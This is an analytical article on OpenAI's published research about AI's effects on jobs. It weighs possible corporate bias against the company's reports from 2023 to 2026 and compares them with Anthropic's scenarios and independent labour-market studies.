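The right to review caused the largest fall in the survey. Economists reacted more strongly (55%) than the general public (46%), though they were more forgiving of conflicts overall.

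The percentages are less exact than they look, because people chose from seven phrases that Barrios and colleagues then turned into numbers. A result someone "seriously" distrusted, for example, counted as a 50% fall. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied, and those who did may care more than most about conflicts of interest. The survey also isn't a perfect match for the Exchange, because in places Barrios and colleagues describe the card company's right as a power to block the paper, and OpenAI hasn't said it has that power.

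Lower trust in OpenAI's economists may be fair, because the available evidence suggests that company research is often more biased than other research. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fabo and others, which found that papers by central bank economists reported larger benefits from their employers' bond-buying programmes than other papers did. In medicine, studies with industry sponsors were 1.4 times as likely as other studies to report statistically significant results in the sponsor's favour. The gap was small in randomised trials but very large in observational studies. OpenAI's usage study was also observational, meaning that its researchers analysed what people did without running an experiment.

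In another of the survey's examples, an author who had taken a $10,000 consulting fee lost 37% of readers' trust, while one who had taken $1 million lost only 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits unconscious bias better than the sale of results, since a bribe a hundred times larger should influence results much more. An OpenAI economist with a good salary, shares in the company and friends at work could lean towards favourable findings without lying or being instructed by Lehane or Kwon.

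Potential conflicts of interest are also common in economics research outside OpenAI. Barrios and colleagues estimated that 39% of papers in the *American Economic Review*, one of the profession's leading journals, had one, and restricted data was among the most common kinds. They want literature reviews, promotion committees and courts to give such papers less weight, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Infographic Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* (2025). That would penalise honest papers along with biased ones, giving honest companies a reason to prove that they don't interfere.

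The obvious way for OpenAI to do this would be to keep its checks for privacy and legal compliance but give up the right to ask for "appropriate context". In the survey, economists' trust in a company rose by about 20% when it gave up its right of review. The general public's trust rose by only 3%, which could have been chance. Such a promise would therefore do much more to convince economists than voters.

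## What OpenAI has published on jobs and the economy

Outsiders can see only the research OpenAI has released, not any studies it held back. In 2025, the year Cunningham left, OpenAI's economists published mostly on how people used ChatGPT and how it helped them. In 2026, after WIRED reported the complaint, the company published several reports on where AI might reduce the demand for workers.

### The 2023 baseline

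Most of this work still builds on *GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 paper on exposure. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They separated tasks that needed only the model from tasks that also needed software built around it.

Suppose a job has twenty equally important tasks. The model alone could halve the time for three of them, and with extra software it could do the same for another eight. The job is 15% exposed to the model alone and 55% exposed if someone builds all the software. For a middle estimate, Eloundou and colleagues gave the software-dependent tasks half weight, which makes this job 35% exposed. Across all US jobs, they estimated that about 15% of tasks were exposed to the model alone and between 47% and 56% were exposed with the extra software.

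Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, as did jobs that rely on writing and programming. Jobs that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. The human raters and GPT-4 largely agreed, but the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers matched a sample of their own answers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A company that wanted to publish only good news would have had some reason to withhold this paper, since newspapers could read it as a list of jobs at risk, and did. But investors could also take the same numbers as a sign that the product might matter to most of the economy. The work is unusually easy for outsiders to check, because the list of tasks is public and anyone can rate them again. *Science* later published a version.

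### Uses, skills and minutes saved in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI released the paper *Unlocking Economic Opportunity*. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has proof its tools are making workers more productive*, learning made up 20% of ChatGPT use, writing and communication 18%, and programming, data science and mathematics 7%. These figures don't prove that ChatGPT makes workers more productive. The paper also drew on reports of time savings from lawyers, teachers, customer support agents and others.

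Three more publications came out in September, the month Cunningham left, including the usage study he had co-written. OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) described the company's plans to teach AI skills to everyone from shop staff to software engineers, and said that it "can’t predict 'X jobs by Y date'". That position is defensible, but a few weeks later Cunningham was urging economists to attempt such predictions.

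The company also tested its models on realistic work from 44 occupations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with their own answers for comparison. Each occupation had 30 reviewed tasks, five of which OpenAI made public. Either result could have been awkward, because weak performance would give customers less reason to buy the models and strong performance would give workers more reason to worry.

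Chatterji discussed the usage study with reporters that autumn, and Nextgov ran the headline *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025). He said that elected officials could learn from the paper how consumers use AI. The paper had no data on employment, so it could not show whether AI was replacing workers.

On 8 December, the day before WIRED's article, OpenAI published *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), in which business users reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI had surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies and combined their answers with its usage records. Three-quarters of the workers said AI had made their output faster or better, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025).

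People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them some other way. The figures also come from current users, and anyone who found the tools useless had probably stopped using them. OpenAI added that ChatGPT messages had grown eightfold in a year, and that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem, had grown 320-fold. Both numbers measure use of the product and don't show how much companies gain from it.

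Even if the survey is right, the savings could help or harm workers. Forty-eight minutes is a tenth of an eight-hour day, so a company with 100 employees who each save that much gains the work of ten people. It could serve more customers, let everyone go home early, or employ ten fewer people. A survey about time saved doesn't show which of these happens.

### The jobs transition framework

OpenAI came closest to estimating job displacement in April 2026, when *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorted 921 US occupations by what AI might do to them in the short term. Alex Martin Richmond is a labour economist who had worked at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market. She said in a recorded discussion, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (OpenAI, 2026), that she had joined the company in December, so OpenAI probably hadn't been withholding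 the framework since Cunningham's time there.

Richmond first estimated each occupation's exposure to AI, which is the share of working time spent on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had marked as exposed, with or without extra software. If those tasks fill 28 hours of a 40-hour week, the job is 70% exposed. She used ratings from 2023 to measure AI's reach in 2026. Several generations of models have come out since those ratings were made, so her group of little-affected jobs is probably too large.

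Richmond then asked whether the work needs a person. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted occupations by whether they require physical presence, a licensed or accountable human, or a relationship such as a teacher's with a class. Court reporters are among the workers most exposed to AI on some measures, but most US jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript. Richmond didn't count preference as a requirement, so customer service work didn't qualify just because many callers would rather talk to a human.

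The remaining question was whether customers would buy more of a service if AI made it cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price. Richmond used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, to estimate this elasticity for each occupation by predicting how a 10% price cut would affect sales over the next two to three years.

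Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. If the elasticity is −0.4, sales rise by 4% and employment falls to 93.6% of its old level (1.04 × 0.9). If it is −1.5, sales rise by 15% and employment rises to 103.5%. But prices usually fall by less than the labour saving, because firms have other costs. If wages are half of a firm's costs, the price falls by only about 5%. Sales then rise by 7.5% even at an elasticity of −1.5, and employment falls by about 3%. The number of jobs that "grow with AI" therefore depends on labour's share of costs, and Richmond gave no formula for this step.

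Her answers to the three questions put every occupation into one of four groups.

| Can AI do much of the work? | Would fewer workers be needed? | Could the work go on with far less human involvement? | Group | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher automation risk | 18% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Will reorganise | 24% |
| Yes | No | | Grow with AI | 12% |
| No | | | Less immediate change | 46% |

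The 18% is about 27 million jobs, including those of data-entry clerks, telemarketers and proofreaders. It became the headline figure, but Richmond also wrote that the 24% of jobs that will reorganise "may see declining employment". By her reasoning, AI could reduce employment in 42% of US jobs, or about 62 million. She stressed that none of these shares is a forecast of job losses, and a job in the 42% could easily survive.

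OpenAI's own summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a post in the Global Affairs section of its website, was gentler. It said the 24% were "likely to reorganize rather than disappear" and that AI might reduce the labour needed "for some activities". Kollmeyer's MarketWatch article, *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, was gentler still. She presented the study as a reply to gloomier forecasts and wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. She also wrote that the riskiest jobs had the least actual AI use, whereas Richmond had found that they had the most.

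The groups don't look very stable. Richmond listed software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and Kollmeyer reported that software engineering could grow with AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's post put software developers among the jobs that will reorganise. A student choosing a degree would draw opposite conclusions from the two. Richmond left further details of the method to a later technical appendix, and an outsider can't reproduce the 18% from her report without the exact cut-offs.

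The elasticities are the weakest part, as Richmond acknowledged. She called them "GPT-generated proxies" and no substitute for evidence of cause and effect. The model estimated an elasticity of −0.3 to −0.45 for teachers, while the outside estimate she cited, from Wisconsin, was −0.72. If the model was wrong, it made the outlook for teachers' jobs look worse than it should, so this error would not favor OpenAI.

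### Checking the framework against real data

Richmond compared her groups with work-related ChatGPT messages from the second half of 2025. If a task took up 2% of US working time but only 1% of those messages, she counted it as half "realized". She counted no task as more than fully realized.

| Group | Share of task time AI could affect | Share realised in ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% |
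| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Will reorganise | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% |

Richmond took this pattern as support for the framework. But ChatGPT use is nearly as high in jobs that might grow as in jobs at higher risk, so usage mostly separates exposed jobs from unexposed ones, which the 2023 ratings could already do. OpenAI also overstated the result in its post, writing that use was about three times as prevalent in the most at-risk occupations as across the workforce. Weighting the four groups by size gives a workforce average of 13.5%, which makes the ratio about 1.8. Richmond had compared the most at-risk occupations with jobs facing less immediate pressure.

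The realised shares also don't measure how much work ChatGPT does. They compare one mix of tasks with another, so they wouldn't change if everyone doubled their use while asking for the same things.

The most important test for displacement used government unemployment data. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose from 3.3% to 3.6% in the higher-risk jobs, and from 4.5% to 5.1% in the jobs where Richmond expected little change. If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the higher-risk jobs.

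However, she grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation. A graduate looking for a first job has no recent occupation, and people who give up looking aren't counted as unemployed. The test could therefore miss a fall in hiring. OpenAI conceded in its post that AI's effects might appear first in hiring, entry-level work or wages.

Daniel Rock, a Wharton economist who co-wrote the exposure paper, said in the discussion with Richmond that firms have to redesign their work before a new technology pays off. Meanwhile they spend money and staff time for little return, so productivity may dip before it rises. If he is right, the quiet labour market of early 2026 is weak evidence of what the labour market will look like in 2028.

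OpenAI used the same method for *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*, its June 2026 report on which jobs in the EU are at risk.

### Workers who cross into other people's jobs

In later reports, OpenAI shifted its focus from whole occupations to individual tasks. On 25 June 2026 it published *How agents are transforming work*, about how people give longer tasks to Codex, its coding agent. The report drew partly on the habits of OpenAI's own staff, who are not typical office workers.

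A month later, OpenAI published a series called *Work at the Frontier*. *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) reports on more than 800,000 messages from US users. About 16.8% of work messages were about tasks that belong to another occupation, as when a salesperson analyses customer data instead of sending it to an analyst. Among messages specific to any occupation, the share was 43.5%. *Work at the Frontier* takes people's occupations from the roles that customers entered when they signed up for ChatGPT Business.

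Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) reports that the researchers didn't measure whether this work changed hiring decisions or whether the salesperson's analysis was any good. They also couldn't tell whether AI had created the extra work or only helped with duties people already had. The smallest businesses had the highest share, nearly 19%, and many of them never had an analyst whom AI could replace.

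OpenAI published a sequel, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), in September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026) gives its main figures. Among about 6,200 workers, cross-occupation tasks that they had tried before grew from 13.1% of their work with AI in April to 25.9% in July. Some of that growth is automatic, since the number of tasks a person has tried can only increase. A better comparison is between workers who had done such a task in one month and similar workers who had not. Those who had done it had a 23.6% chance of doing it the next month, compared with 8.4% for the others.

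On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published another *Work at the Frontier* report, this time with Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Freelance work is a good place to look for displacement because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. According to OpenAI's summary, clients were changing what they hired freelancers to do, asking for new combinations of skills, and budgeting more for projects that involved AI.

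Larger budgets for AI-related freelance projects mostly reflect more work. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others of the same type, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

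Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA studied the same marketplace independently of OpenAI, following 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Education, experience and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. Both studies can be right, since one compares AI projects with other projects and the UCLA study follows freelancers whose work AI can imitate. OpenAI's summary alone gives a much more favorable picture of freelancing than it does when read with the UCLA paper.

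### Who picks the questions

In *The “How” and “Why”*, an undated post from 2026, OpenAI's economists described how they choose topics. They listed layoffs among the things they measure and pointed to Work at the Frontier as the series covering that part of the labour market. They said their role was to inform people but "not overclaim". They did not mention anyone outside the team approving topics or papers.

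OpenAI set the priority questions for the Economic Research Exchange and chose among the proposals, favouring people who had published in the field or could bring their own data. Such data is useful because a study of displacement most needs pay records from outside the company. The first group of researchers includes Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, who studies how technology affects workers, and Edward Miguel of Berkeley.

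The three economists in residence appear to have more freedom. OpenAI says that Annie Liang, Avinash Collis and Prasanna Tambe are there part-time "to lead their own work", whereas its visiting graduate students contribute to the team's. But OpenAI hasn't explained whether residents need approval to publish, or whether it can block Exchange papers after reviewing them. The shortest Exchange projects were to take two to six months, so their first results are due between about October 2026 and February 2027.

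OpenAI Signals lets outsiders study their own questions without asking permission. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that anyone may reuse and adapt with credit. The August update, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, added country-level data and reported that images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide. An economist could use the October figures on work activities to check whether countries where people use ChatGPT more for a certain kind of work have lost more jobs in it. The result would only be suggestive, because countries differ in many other ways.

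### The record by date

The table lists the main publications. The judgments about whether each one could embarrass OpenAI are based on its research question, because a company takes on that risk when it chooses what to study.

| Date | Publication | Question | Could the answer embarrass OpenAI? | Main finding | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *GPTs are GPTs* | Which tasks could AI speed up? | Yes | 80% of US workers could have a tenth of their tasks affected | Largely |
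| July 2025 | *Unlocking Economic Opportunity* | How does ChatGPT help people work? | Slightly | Learning and writing are leading uses | No |
| September 2025 | Usage study | What do people use ChatGPT for? | Slightly | Most messages aren't about work | Methods, but not messages |
| September 2025 | *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* | How should workers prepare? | No | A training plan, with no job forecast | Little to check |
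| September 2025 | Test on 44 occupations | Can models do experts' tasks? | Yes | They can do some as well as humans | Partly |
| December 2025 | Enterprise report | What do businesses gain? | Somewhat | Users report saving 40–60 minutes a day | No |
| April 2026 | Jobs transition framework | Which jobs face pressure first? | Yes | 18% at higher risk, and 24% may shrink | Partly |
| June 2026 | Paper on agents | How do people delegate work to AI? | Slightly | Work is moving from chats to longer tasks | No |
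| June 2026 | EU framework | Which EU jobs face pressure first? | Yes | About 14% at relatively high risk | Partly |
| July and September 2026 | Work at the Frontier | Do workers take on other jobs' tasks? | Somewhat | 16.8% of work messages cross occupations | No |
| February to October 2026 | Signals | How does use vary by place and activity? | Slightly | Use across 165 work activities | Totals only |
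| November 2026 | Upwork study | How is freelance demand changing? | Yes | Demand is shifting, and AI projects are larger | No |

None of the five publications from 2025 examined who was losing work or might lose it, although the test on 44 occupations came close. That fits the allegation that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish on economic harm. The allegation fits 2026 less well, because the company published two reports on jobs at risk within seven months of WIRED's article and followed them with a study of a market where displacement would be easy to see.

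OpenAI may have made the change in response to the criticism, or Richmond may have continued working on her existing subject after she joined. Research is also slow, and a small team that began studying jobs in 2025 might have had nothing to publish until 2026. Five publications are too few to choose between these explanations, and all three could be partly true.

The list also can't show whether OpenAI withheld anything, since it includes only published papers. What the sources said about 2025 could be true despite the later reports, and OpenAI could have published little that year without withholding anything. But by April 2026 an OpenAI economist could publish the view that AI might shrink employment in a large share of American jobs, so it is wrong to say that the company still won't address the subject.

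OpenAI has published studies of how AI could affect jobs and how people use ChatGPT, but none of these studies estimates how many jobs the company's products have eliminated or created.

### Anthropic's scenarios

OpenAI's rival Anthropic has been willing to put numbers on a bad economic outcome. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and co-authors, who thank Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig for comments. They divided workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs, and all others. In their model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks, and the people who lose that work are unemployed while they look for jobs elsewhere.

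| By 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment falls by about 4% |
| Extreme change | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is 99% of what it would have been (45/60 × 1.32), assuming their share would otherwise have stayed the same. Practically all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% below their path without AI, and wages in other jobs end up 34% above it, because the model leaves out robots that could do physical work.

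The scenarios aren't predictions, and the economists attached no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the middle scenario. Readers can change the assumptions in an online version of the model, which makes the work easier to challenge than Richmond's groups.

Alarming forecasts can also serve a company's interests, so the fact that Anthropic's numbers are worse doesn't show that it is the honest company. A warning that AI may soon do half of all office work also implies that the product is extraordinarily valuable, and it may help win support for regulations that large developers can afford but small ones can't. Publishing an extreme scenario without a probability attracts attention at little risk, because nobody can later show that it was wrong.

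The two companies' papers also cover different questions. Richmond examined where pressure might appear in the next few years, and the Anthropic paper examines what would follow if AI advanced at various speeds. But OpenAI could have published its own scenarios, and none of the publications in the table gives an unemployment rate for a future with rapid AI progress.

### What outside researchers have found

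The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI came out in August 2025, a few weeks before Cunningham left. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for many US employers. In the first version of their paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, a drop the economists presented as an early warning. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

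Their charts, which now run to 2026, follow only firms that stayed in the data for five years, so they leave out hiring by new companies. A more serious objection comes from a 2026 paper by Iscenko and Millet, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. They also found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and they think rising interest rates explain it better than AI does. The age pattern doesn't rule this out, because a firm that is short of money often stops hiring juniors before it lays off experienced staff.

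Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole labour market instead. They reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Their 14 October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

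The Stanford and Yale findings are compatible. If, hypothetically, young people in the most exposed jobs were 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.26%. That would be hard to see in national statistics, but it would matter a great deal to people looking for their first job.

Surveys can miss the same people. A poll of 1,250 employed adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), put AI job losses at about 3% of workers and found that 6% had moved into jobs AI created. Because the poll covered only employed people, it left out anyone who had lost a job and was still without one.

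OpenAI could help settle the argument over interest rates, because it knows which companies bought ChatGPT for their staff and when. An economist with those dates and payroll records could compare junior hiring at firms that bought it early with junior hiring at similar firms that bought it a year later. All of them faced the same interest rates, so a gap that opened after the early firms adopted ChatGPT would point more strongly to AI as the cause.
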